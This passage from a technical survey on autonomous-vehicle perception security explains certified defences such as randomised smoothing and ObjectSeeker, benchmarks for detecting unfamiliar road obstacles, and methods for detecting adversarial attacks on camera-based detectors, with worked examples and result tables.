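| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based opponents | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% |

CAT and the rule-based method each did best on their own scenes, much as adversarially trained detectors do best against the attacks they trained on. Every kind of adversarial training still helped against the unfamiliar generator. SAGE's close second place in both columns is the most encouraging result here, although the differences between the three methods are often within the variation between runs. SAGE and AlignADV come from overlapping teams and use the same simulator and source of traffic, so their results do not independently confirm each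 other.

A realistic, solvable scene may still be unfair. AlignADV's expert driver has access to every other vehicle's exact position over the next few moments, so it can avoid collisions that a car with ordinary sensors could not predict.

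## Can protection against an attack be proved?

A developer can prove that a model resists certain attacks, but existing proofs cover only narrow threat models. For object detectors, they apply either to changes far too faint to see or to patches designed to make the detector miss objects, and the patch proofs cover only some of the objects in an image.

Most robustness figures cover only the attacks that researchers tried, so a better attack might still succeed, as Li and colleagues showed with RobustDet. *Certified robustness* means a proof that no input change within a stated budget alters the output, whatever the attack method.

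An exact certification method determines whether a harmful change exists within the budget. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, which ruled out most useful vision models. A conservative method either proves that no harmful change exists or gives no answer, sometimes even when the image is safe. The certificates below are all conservative, so their scores are lower bounds on robustness.

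### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can give any classifier a certificate. The method makes many copies of an image and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. It then runs the classifier on each copy and outputs the most common label.

The strength of the certificate depends on how clearly that label wins. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label stays the same if the attacker's change δ has a length $\|\delta\|_2$ (the square root of the summed squared changes) below

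$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign". $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

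The attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The defender knows only that 99% of the original cloud gets the label "stop sign", so must assume the worst possible boundary between the two labels. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A shift of 0.58 moves the centre onto the boundary and ties the vote, but any smaller shift leaves "stop sign" in the majority. Without more information about the classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius.

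In practice the program has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Fewer copies give a weaker certificate. With noise of 0.25, even if all the copies agree, the radius cannot exceed 0.38 with 100 copies or about 0.95 with 100,000.

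With smoothing, the attacker's one remaining option inside the radius is to stop the program from answering. A change slightly smaller than $R$ can do this by making the vote too close, and a vehicle would have to treat the missing answer as a failure of perception.

### How far the proof reaches

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3 they certified only 12%, and the noise of 1.0 they needed lowered clean accuracy to 44%.

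These radii are very small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.58 evenly over the 602,112 values in a 448 by 448 image, each value changes by about a fifth of one brightness level out of 255. The usual limit of 8/255 per value allows a total length of 24.

Patches are even harder to certify against with this formula. A 50 by 50 colour patch contains 7,500 numbers, and changing each by 0.5 gives a change of length $0.5\sqrt{7500} \approx 43$, about 75 times the certified radius. Certifying a radius that large with 99% agreement would require noise with a standard deviation of about 19, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no classifier could recognise anything in an image that noisy.

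### From labels to boxes

For the coordinates of a box, *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes the median of the predictions from the noisy copies. A vote does not work here, because two copies rarely produce exactly the same number. An average would give only a weak guarantee, because a few wild predictions can move it a long way.

They prove that if the attacker's change is shorter than ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the coordinates that the detector predicts for noisy copies of the original image:

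$$\underline{p} = \Phi\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With their values of ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If 85% of the noisy copies put the left edge of a pedestrian's box between pixels 196 and 205, and the rest are split equally on either side, no attack within the budget can move the median outside that range.

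Each of the four coordinates has a lower and an upper limit, which gives 16 extreme boxes. The program compares all 16 with the true box and certifies the detection if each has an overlap of at least 50%. It treats the label as a fifth number and certifies it only if its lower and upper limits are the same.

The harder problem is matching boxes for the same object across the noisy copies, since the number and order of boxes can change. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by label and by position on a three-by-three grid, then sort them by location. They also remove most of the noise from each copy before running the detector. Without that step, certified AP50 fell from 4.18 to 0.44.

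The results are weak even for such a small budget. On MS-COCO, the plain YOLOv3 detector scored 48.66 AP50 on clean images and the smoothed version scored 31.93. The smoothed version's certified score, the minimum guaranteed under any attack within the budget, was 4.21. With Faster R-CNN, the certified score was 1.54. Each image needed 2,000 noisy copies, so detection took about 2,000 times as much computation.

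The smoothed detector may be more robust than its certificate shows. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it with 20 PGD steps, recall (the share of objects found) fell by only 1.1%. But they estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might have reduced recall further.

### How ObjectSeeker hides a patch

A patch is confined to one region, so a mask can cover it completely. The detector's output for the masked image is then the same whatever the attacker printed. This allows a different kind of proof, which holds however strongly the patch changes the pixels.

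*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and ObjectSeeker blanks out one part at a time, which gives 120 masked images. If a cyclist is on the left and a patch is on a lamp post to the right, several masks cover the patch and leave the cyclist visible. The defender can choose these masks without knowing the patch's size, shape or position.

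The program runs an ordinary detector on the original image and on all 120 masked ones. It discards a box from a masked image if a box of the same class in the original image covers more than 60% of it, since the two probably show the same object. It then merges the remaining boxes that overlap and adds them to the output.

An attacker could try to exploit the step that removes duplicates. Suppose the cyclist's true box covers 10,000 pixels. When a mask hides the patch, the detector draws a box of 6,000 pixels, 500 of which lie outside the true box. The patch is still visible in the original image, where it might produce a false box that makes the program discard the good one as a duplicate. To do that, the false box must cover more than 3,600 pixels of the good one. At most 500 of those lie outside the true box, so the false box covers more than 3,100 pixels, or 31%, of the cyclist's true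 box.

To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues repeat this check for every position the patch could take. In the main test, the attacker has one square patch that covers 1% of the image, about 45 by 45 pixels out of 448 by 448. Certification guarantees that the output includes a correctly labelled box covering at least part of the object.

The table gives the percentage of all objects that could be certified. "Far" means more than a tenth of the image away from the object. DetectorGuard is an earlier certified defence that raises an alarm instead of recovering the object, and its guarantee does not cover the label.

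| Defence, detector and images | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR, VOC | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin, VOC | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR, VOC | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR, MS-COCO | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin, MS-COCO | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR, MS-COCO | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

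The detectors were set to find 80% of objects on clean VOC images and 60% on MS-COCO, so the certified shares cannot exceed those figures. The last column matters most for driving, because an attacker who can put a patch anywhere will put it on the object itself. At best, ObjectSeeker certifies fewer than a quarter of objects against such an attacker.

Clean accuracy falls by only 0.7 to 1.4 points of AP50, whereas the best adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on VOC lost more than 10. The main drawback is computing time. *AdROD* measured ObjectSeeker at 96.6 times the running time of the plain detector, though Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics cards and other optimisations can bring the delay down to 40 milliseconds per image. *AdROD* also found that one kind of patch on cars succeeded in 91.3% of frames both with and without ObjectSeeker.

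ObjectSeeker's certificate also does not guarantee a well-placed box, because it sets no upper limit on the box's size. A box labelled "person" around the entire street would satisfy it, but a planner could not use that box to steer around the person. *AdROD*, by contrast, counts an attack as successful if the box is badly placed. When Xiang and colleagues required the box to cover more of the object, the certified share for patches on the object fell sharply.

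### Certified results since 2025

ObjectSeeker still seems to be the standard certified defence for bounding-box detection. *AdROD* used it as a baseline in 2026, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared it with nine defences that offer no proof. Under an existing patch attack, two of those, PAD and NutNet, kept average precision above 80%, while ObjectSeeker scored about 70%. These scores were measured against that one attack, so they don't show how well PAD and NutNet would do against the worst possible patch.

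*PatchDEMUX* (2025) reports a certified average precision of 44.9% on MS-COCO, but for an easier task. Its model lists the kinds of object in an image without locating them, which a vehicle would also need to do. At the setting where it is guaranteed to find half of the correct labels, at least 56% of the labels it gives are correct.

Certificates also exist for segmentation, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) cites a 2023 certificate against patches. *CertMask* (2025) proposes a more efficient choice of masks.

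Another problem is that ObjectSeeker's certification needs the true boxes, so developers can run it only on labelled test images. It gives the share of test objects that the defence protects, but a vehicle on the road cannot use it to check whether the defence protects the detection of a cyclist ahead. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

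### What a certificate leaves out

The size limit for a patch is a share of the image, but a real patch has a fixed physical size. When a car halves its distance to a sign, a patch on the sign covers about four times as many pixels, so a patch within the 1% limit at 20 metres can exceed it at 10 metres. Xiang and colleagues found that patches covering up to 10% of the image made little difference if they did not touch the object, but the certified share fell steadily as patches on the object got larger.

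Protection against several patches is harder to prove, because the masks must hide all of them at once. In a test on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, the certified share was 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches on it. The program combined the masks in pairs, and 120 masks make more than 7,000 pairs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses* notes that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

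ObjectSeeker's proof also covers only attacks that hide objects, not those that make the detector report false ones. The defence could make false reports easier to cause, because it keeps boxes from masked images unless they duplicate one from the original. A false box may therefore reach the output if the patch produces it in just one of the 121 detector runs.

A correct proof gives no protection if the threat model is wrong. A dotted sticker on the camera lens can affect the whole picture, so a mask that covered everything it affected would leave no image in which to detect objects. A patch certificate that also covered misleading road signs would make the car ignore genuine signs of the same size.

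Certificates do not help with unfamiliar objects. ObjectSeeker can certify only objects that the detector finds when part of the image is hidden, so it cannot protect an object that the detector never recognises. A smoothing certificate shows that a label is stable, whether or not it is correct. If a two-class model labels an overturned lorry "clear road" in 99% of noisy copies, the wrong label gets the same certified radius of 0.58 as the correctly labelled stop sign.

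## How well does anomaly detection find unfamiliar objects on the road?

On standard benchmarks, the best anomaly detectors find most unfamiliar objects on the road surface while flagging less than 0.1% of the normal pixels there. They do much worse when they have to process the whole image, and many also do much worse on roads unlike those in their training data. Even a low error rate per frame can produce dozens of false alarms an hour.

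Anomaly detection is meant for objects that the model never learned to recognise. It flags parts of the scene that are unlike the training data, without naming the objects in them.

### Why an unknown object gets a familiar label

A segmentation model can only choose from a fixed list of classes. Models trained on Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes, have 19. For each pixel, the network computes a number $z_k$ for every class $k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

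$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 100%, so the model has to assign a pixel on a lost mattress to one of them. Suppose the classes are road, car and person, and the model gives them scores of (1, 6, 2) for a pixel on an ordinary car and (−4, 1, −3) for one on the mattress. Every score is lower for the mattress, which means weaker evidence for every class, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and these are the same for both pixels. The model therefore labels both pixels "car" with a probability of 97.6%.

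An anomaly detector computes an anomaly score for each pixel. Neighbouring pixels with scores above a threshold form a region, which the software can report as one object. In *SAFe*, for example, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold that best balances missed and falsely flagged pixels on validation images, then use a general-purpose segmentation model to separate objects that touch.

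A single threshold for the whole image often works badly. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows an image in which a low threshold captures the complete object along with a lot of background, while a higher one removes the background and part of the object. Its method first draws boxes around suspicious objects, then sets one threshold inside the boxes and another outside. The boxes were not reliable enough to use alone, since treating everything outside them as normal raised FPR95 from 17.74% to 28.50% on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs. The full method instead lowered it to 4.78%.

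### Ways to score a pixel

The simplest score is one minus the *maximum softmax probability*:

$$s = 1 - \max_k p_k.$$

It needs no extra training and works when the network assigns similar probabilities to several classes. It fails on the mattress above, which scores only 0.024, the same as the car.

Distance methods use the features inside the network instead of its final probabilities. If $h$ is the feature vector of a pixel, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and Σ the covariance of the features, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

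$$d = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}.$$

With a single feature, this is just the number of standard deviations from the nearest average. The formula assumes that each class forms one compact cloud, which is a poor description of a class like "building". PixOOD, a newer method, stores 1,000 typical feature vectors per class and measures the distance to the nearest one. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, explain how it combines this distance with a classifier's output to get a ratio $r_c$, which is high for image patches that resemble class $c$. The score is

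$$s = 1 - \max_c F_c(r_c),$$

where $F_c$ is the share of normal training patches of class $c$ with a ratio no higher than $r_c$. If a patch has a higher ratio than only 2% of the road patches, and does even worse for every other class, its score is 0.98.

Energy scores keep the information that softmax throws away:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The energy is −6.02 for the car pixel and −1.02 for the mattress pixel, so a threshold between these values separates them. Real networks don't always produce weaker evidence for unfamiliar objects, so PEBAL (2022) trains them to. It adds a class for abstaining and raises the energy of pixels on example anomalies.

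Retraining the network in this way can make its ordinary labels worse. RPL, short for residual pattern learning (2023), avoids this by freezing the segmentation network and training a small extra block. If $g$ is the last part of the network, which turns features into class numbers, the block computes a correction $r(h)$ and the anomaly score uses

$$z' = g\big(h + r(h)\big)$$

instead of $g(h)$. Training keeps the correction's effect small on normal pixels and makes the network uncertain on anomalous ones. The ordinary labels still come from $g(h)$.

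Mask methods score whole regions. The network proposes perhaps 100 masks, each with a probability $m_i(x)$ of covering pixel $x$ and a probability $c_{ik}$ of showing class $k$. A common score is

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k \sum_i c_{ik}\, m_i(x).$$

A pixel can lie outside every mask, because the mask probabilities don't have to add up to one. If the only mask that partly covers the mattress has $m = 0.2$ and is 90% likely to be a car, the score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. RbA ("rejected by all") follows the same idea and flags regions that don't fit any known class.

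### Training with pasted objects

PEBAL, RPL, OoDDINO and the mask method Mask2Anomaly need examples of anomalies in training, while maximum softmax, Mahalanobis distance and PixOOD do not. Developers usually make the examples by cutting objects out of MS-COCO photographs and pasting them into street scenes. RbA can be trained with or without these examples, so its results give some idea of the benefit. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists RbA's average precision on one benchmark as 60.96% without pasted objects and 70.81% with them.

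Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that detectors trained on pasted objects learn to find unusual textures, and so overlook a traffic cone or rubbish bin that looks normal but stands in the driving lane. They made about 6,000 training images by moving such objects from elsewhere in the street onto the road. Adding these images to two existing training sets raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.08% to 94.13%, a modest gain, measured on only 60 images.

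Yan and Elger's own method needs neither example anomalies nor retraining. It takes the area the network has labelled as road, fills in the outline and looks for gaps. An image-and-text model called CLIP then compares each gap with short descriptions of the 19 known classes. If one of them fits well, as it would for a gap left by a car, the method discards the gap.

### Four benchmarks

LostAndFound (2016) contains 1,203 evaluation frames showing small obstacles on the road. Huang and colleagues note that its test set includes nine objects that do not appear in training.

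Fishyscapes has two parts. Lost and Found has 100 validation images from LostAndFound, and Static has 30 validation images of street scenes with pasted objects. Methods trained on pasted objects have an advantage on Static, and Yan and Elger consider Lost and Found more realistic.

SegmentMeIfYouCan also has two parts, with hidden labels for the test images. AnomalyTrack has 100 test images containing unknown objects of any size, anywhere in the scene. ObstacleTrack has more than 300 images and focuses on small objects on the road, sometimes at night or in bad weather.

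*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) presents what the team believes is the first public LiDAR dataset of road anomalies with dense 3D labels. It has 72 driving sequences, some with anomalies the team encountered in traffic and others with objects it placed on the road, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards.

Anomalous points are extremely rare in this dataset. *ReinSeg* (2026) counts 87,499 among the 193,879,969 points in 1,960 validation scans, or about 45 per scan among nearly 99,000 normal ones. At an FPR95 of 1%, a detector would flag 989 normal points per scan along with 42 anomalous ones, so only 4% of the flagged points would be anomalous. The early baselines are much worse. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists an FPR95 of 37.34% and an average precision of 6.94% for an ensemble of several networks.

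### Who leads on Fishyscapes?

Liu and colleagues report these results on the Lost and Found validation images. Average precision works as it does for boxes, except that it ranks pixels by their anomaly score.

| Method | Needs example anomalies | FPR95 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 10.36% | 40.34% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 11.24% | 56.57% |
| PEBAL | Yes | 4.76% | 58.81% |
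| RPL | Yes | 2.52% | 70.61% |
| OoDDINO, built on RPL | Yes | 0.06% | 93.12% |

OoDDINO achieved an excellent result, reducing FPR95 by a factor of 42 compared with RPL, but AUROC hardly changed. Liu and colleagues report that AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one, rose from 99.39% for RPL to 99.42% for OoDDINO. These results can both be true only if OoDDINO did very badly on the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalous pixels. On average, more than 10% of normal pixels must have scored higher than those pixels did.

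FPR95 ignores the last 5% of anomalous pixels, which may include entire objects. If a sofa covers 9,600 pixels and four distant bricks cover 100 each, a detector that finds the sofa but none of the bricks has caught 96% of the anomalous pixels.

Newer papers differ on which method leads. Mu and colleagues list PixOOD with an FPR95 of 0.54% and an average precision of 93.55%, slightly above OoDDINO's. Delić and colleagues list its figures as 8.9% and 40.6% on what should be the same test. One of the two tables may use a result from a different version of PixOOD or from LostAndFound itself, where PixOOD ranked first when de Martino and colleagues were writing.

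Results for older methods also conflict. Yan and Elger report an FPR95 of 45.63% and an average precision of 6.02% for maximum softmax, both far worse than in the table above. The score depends heavily on the segmentation network that produces the probabilities, so the two studies probably used different networks. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports raising Mask2Anomaly's average precision from 46.0% to 69.5%, but Yan and Elger list 69.41% for Mask2Anomaly without the addition. Small differences in these tables mean very little, and some of the large ones may reflect the set-up more than the method.

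The hidden answers make SegmentMeIfYouCan a better basis for comparison. UNO, in the table below, is a mask method from 2024.

| Method | ObstacleTrack FPR95 | ObstacleTrack average precision | AnomalyTrack FPR95 | AnomalyTrack average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.2% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 96.3% |
| OoDDINO, built on RPL | 0.06% | 94.1% | 7.8% | 87.3% |
| PixOOD | 0.3% | 88.9% | 54.3% | 68.9% |
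| *LARAD* | 0.07% | 90.6% | 2.5% | 96.6% |
| *SAFe* | 0.04% | 95.5% | 4.1% | 95.9% |

*SAFe* leads on small road obstacles. It models the distribution of each known class's features and flags features that are unlikely under every distribution. On AnomalyTrack, *LARAD* has the highest average precision and UNO the lowest FPR95. PixOOD is among the leaders on LostAndFound's small obstacles but does very badly on AnomalyTrack, so good performance on one kind of object is weak evidence of good performance on another.

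### False alarms beside the road

The usual evaluation leaves out every pixel that is not on the road or pavement, so false alarms on buildings and trees in a LostAndFound image don't affect a detector's score. De Martino and colleagues tested two versions of PixOOD with and without this exclusion. One version computes its features with DINOv2 and the other with DINOv3, both general-purpose image networks.

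| Version | Road region: FPR95 | Road region: average precision | Full frame: FPR95 | Full frame: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1.81% | 87.46% | 70.49% | 0.20% |
| DINOv3 | 14.61% | 78.86% | 62.11% | 0.31% |

In the full frame, the DINOv2 version flags about 70% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of anomalous ones, which would make it useless as an alarm.

The full-frame test is somewhat harsh, because a vehicle can ignore a strange-looking balcony. The test probably also counts an unfamiliar object in a front garden as a false alarm, even though flagging it is reasonable. However, a vehicle that ignores everything off the road needs a reliable outline of the road, and it would get no warning of an unfamiliar animal on the verge until it moved onto the road.

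In the same study, the team increased PixOOD's speed from 4 to 75 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a vehicle, and from 9 to 182 on a desktop graphics card. They did this by moving the scoring step from the processor to the graphics chip and compiling the whole program for that chip.

Those speeds are for images 640 pixels wide, while the LostAndFound accuracy is for images 2,048 pixels wide. De Martino and colleagues don't report accuracy on LostAndFound at 640 pixels. Shrinking the images that much would reduce an obstacle 20 pixels wide to about six, less than half the width of the 14-pixel patches that DINOv2 processes. On railway scenes with artificial obstacles, average precision fell moderately, from 43.62% at 1,792 pixels to 39.51% at 640.

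Other leading methods are slower. *LARAD* processes about 14 frames a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, and OoDDINO processes 3.5. *SAFe* takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 214 metres.

### How 0.1% becomes 36 an hour

None of these benchmarks measures how often a driver or planner would receive an alarm. Suppose the road fills 500,000 pixels of an image. At OoDDINO's FPR95 of 0.06%, the detector would flag an average of 300 normal pixels per frame. Those pixels could form a small false obstacle in every frame, or a very large one in one frame out of every 100.

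A false-alarm rate per frame is more useful. At 10 frames a second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour. If 0.1% of them contain a false alarm, that is 36 frames an hour. If the car meets a dangerous unfamiliar object once every 100 hours, there are 3,600 frames with false alarms for each such encounter. If the car braked hard every time, it would endanger the traffic behind it.

For a detector to raise a false alarm in only one frame every 100 hours, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 3.6 million frames. The benchmarks are far too small to measure a rate that low. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in all 1,203 LostAndFound frames, and those frames were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.25%, or 90 false alarms an hour.

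### What video smoothing changes

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to wait until several frames in a row contain an alarm. If false alarms were independent between frames, a rate of 0.1% per frame would produce three in a row about once every 28,000 hours.

Errors on a road are correlated between frames, because the odd shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the following frame. The 36 false frames an hour then belong to about 3.6 episodes averaging 10 frames each, and 81% of these last at least three frames. Smoothing with the three-frame rule therefore leaves 2.9 alarms an hour. Most of the drop from 36 comes from counting episodes instead of frames, and the rule removes only about a fifth of the episodes.

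Smoothing also delays real alarms. If the detector has an independent 80% chance of finding an object in each frame, it takes an average of 1.25 frames to detect the object once and 4.8 frames to detect it three times in a row. At 10 frames per second, the difference is about 0.35 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 10 metres.

A model can also process several frames together instead of smoothing the alarms afterwards. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) compared nine single-frame methods with four video models, including two of their own. Their better model, CC-SAM2, uses SAM 2, a large general-purpose model for video segmentation. On LostAndFound sequences, its FPR95 was 6.22%, compared with 22.81% for the best single-frame method.

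Rai and colleagues credit the use of video, but the size and training of SAM 2 may matter as much. Two other video models had FPR95 values of 27.31% and 57.59%, both worse than the best single-frame method. CC-SAM2 was worse than the best single-frame method at outlining separate obstacles, scoring 14.70% against 46.67% on a measure that counts objects instead of pixels.

CC-SAM2's outputs were not always more consistent between frames. On one dataset, a simple single-frame score got 60.21 on a measure of this consistency, and CC-SAM2 got 43.27. Using more frames did not reliably help. Going from two frames to eight raised FPR95 from 3.48% to 6.13%, possibly because the recordings had only about three frames a second and the scene changed a lot between frames.

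### New cities, bad weather and a carriage

An anomaly score measures how far something is from the training data, so it can be high even when there is no dangerous object. Fog can change the features of the whole image, and a new city has different road surfaces and vehicles. In Schmidt and colleagues' terms, the detector is supposed to find semantic corner cases, but covariate ones also raise its score.

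Delić and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of this effect. They used ISSU, a road-scene benchmark with its own training set, and compared detectors trained on that set with detectors trained on Cityscapes. These are the FPR95 values for obstacles on the road in single images:

| Method | Trained on ISSU | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 1.2% | 90.8% |
| RbA | 1.7% | 68.9% |
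| PEBAL | 1.9% | 40.8% |
| PixOOD | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| *SAFe* | 1.5% | 1.7% |

UNO, RbA and PEBAL performed very well on familiar streets but were almost unusable at this threshold on unfamiliar ones. RbA still had an average precision of 76.1%, so it gave many obstacles high scores. But catching the hardest ones required a threshold so low that RbA also flagged most of the normal scene.

PixOOD and *SAFe* hardly changed. Both use features from frozen networks trained on very large and varied image collections, which probably explains much of their stability. The advantage was smaller for anomalies anywhere in the scene, where *SAFe*'s average precision fell from 58.8% to 32.1%.

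There is less evidence on weather and lighting. Rai and colleagues observed that all their methods, trained on German roads, produced many false positives on Indian roads and even more at night, but they base this on example images. In Mu and colleagues' examples, *LARAD* flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, neither of which resembled anything in its training scenes. The carriage was unfamiliar, so the detector worked as designed, but this is still a nuisance alarm for planning purposes if the carriage is moving with the traffic.

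*SAFe* removes many false alarms by using another model to find road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, then treating those areas as harmless and giving them the lowest possible anomaly score. However, a tree that has fallen across the road is also vegetation, so this step could hide it.

A developer can also raise the threshold in a new city until false alarms return to their old rate. This works well if the new surroundings raise the scores of normal pixels and real anomalies by about the same amount. If they mainly raise the scores of normal pixels, the higher threshold will miss more obstacles. Retraining is safer, and with PixOOD it requires only ordinary recordings from the new city, because the method learns what is normal without examples of anomalies. Someone has to check those recordings, since the detector would learn to treat any unlabelled obstacle in them as normal.

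## Can a vehicle detect that its perception is under attack?

A vehicle can detect many attacks that its developers prepared for, in some tests almost without error. There is much less evidence that it can detect an attack by someone who knows how the detector works. Few tests have compared one kind of sensor with another.

Anomaly detection looks for unfamiliar objects, while attack detection looks for signs that someone has manipulated the input. An anomaly detector can miss an attack because a manipulated input may look familiar to the model.

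### Why an attack need not look unusual

In the previous section, a pixel on an ordinary car had scores of (1, 6, 2) for road, car and person. Suppose an attack changes these scores to (6, 1, 2). The model then labels the pixel "road" with a probability of 97.6%. The maximum softmax probability and the energy don't depend on which class has which score, so both stay the same, and an anomaly detector based on either one would miss the change.

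An attacker can also aim for a low anomaly score directly. If $s(x')$ is the anomaly score of the altered image, the attacker looks for a change that maximises

$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda\, s(x'),$$

where λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed. A detector that is itself a neural network has gradients that the attacker can follow, just like the model it protects.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties people believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker did not know which one was in use.

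In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found something similar with simulated driving images. They attacked the cameras with blur, faint changes that create ghost objects, and coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference. An anomaly method based on the features of clean images recognised every blurred image, but it put nearly all the clean images and all the ghost-object images in the same class as the images with coloured strips.

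### Looking for the patch

Many adversarial patches have dense, high-contrast detail that ordinary objects rarely have. Patch-removal methods search for this texture and smooth or cover it before the image reaches the detector. SAC (Segment and Complete), for example, marks suspicious pixels, extends the marked area to a complete patch and masks it. LGS smooths areas where the brightness changes sharply, and Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict.

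*AdROD* tested all three on the YOLO detector. These are the attack success rates per frame, in per cent:

| Attack | No defence | SAC | LGS | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch on a person | 58.7 | 12.4 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Rectangular patch on a person | 68.5 | 63.5 | 56.3 | 58.7 |
| Wide patch by a traffic light | 72.9 | 13.1 | 35.1 | 54.7 |
| SysAdv patch on a stop sign | 72.8 | 72.8 | 52.1 | 65.5 |
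| Smooth SysAdv patch on a stop sign | 37.5 | 37.5 | 41.4 | 48.3 |

SAC works very well on the square, noisy patches it was designed for, but does nothing against the stop-sign patches. LGS and Jedi made the smooth patch more effective than it was without a defence. But without a defence, the smooth patch was only about half as effective as the original patch, so a texture check can still force the attacker to use a weaker pattern.

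Defences that remove patches can also damage the image. LGS lowered mAP50 on clean images from 56.2 to 47.2, probably because real objects also have sharp edges, while SAC lowered it only to 55.8. If a patch covers most of a sign, even a perfect mask leaves little of the sign to detect.

### Two models, one scene

Another approach is to run two models on the same image and check whether they agree. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately. The models agree on an object if they give it the same label and their boxes overlap by at least 50%. If they report $N_{det}$ and $N_{seg}$ objects and agree on $M$ of them, the consistency score is

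$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}.$$

With 8 and 12 objects and agreement on 6, the score is 12/20, or 0.6. A score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

The team attacked one model at a time on 1,000 driving images from the BDD100k dataset, using 40 PGD steps and a budget of 16/255. The AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones was above 85% for all 30 pairs of models and reached 99.9% for the best pairs.

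Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar networks. Although an attack on one model transfers easily to a similar one, the attack damaged the two models in different ways. For example, it made one detector report far more false riders and motorcycles than the segmentation model did.

An adaptive attacker can try to make both models err in the same way. For one pair, the average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 when the attack targeted only the detector, and 0.34 when it targeted both models. Adding a term to the attack that rewarded similar outputs raised the score to 0.52, while both models still missed nearly everything. When this term had the most weight, the AUC fell to 95%.

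Even that may not be good enough for a vehicle. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 95% catches only 22% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame (the rate that gave 36 false alarms an hour in the previous section). A detector with an AUC of 99.9% catches 90%.

A stronger attack could probably lower the AUC further. The attack compared the models' raw proposals, before duplicate boxes are removed, while the defence compares the final boxes. The team acknowledges that the attack's loss function could be improved. In *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) describe a similar check developed in GuardAI, an EU research project. They call attacks that preserve agreement between models the most critical subject for future work.

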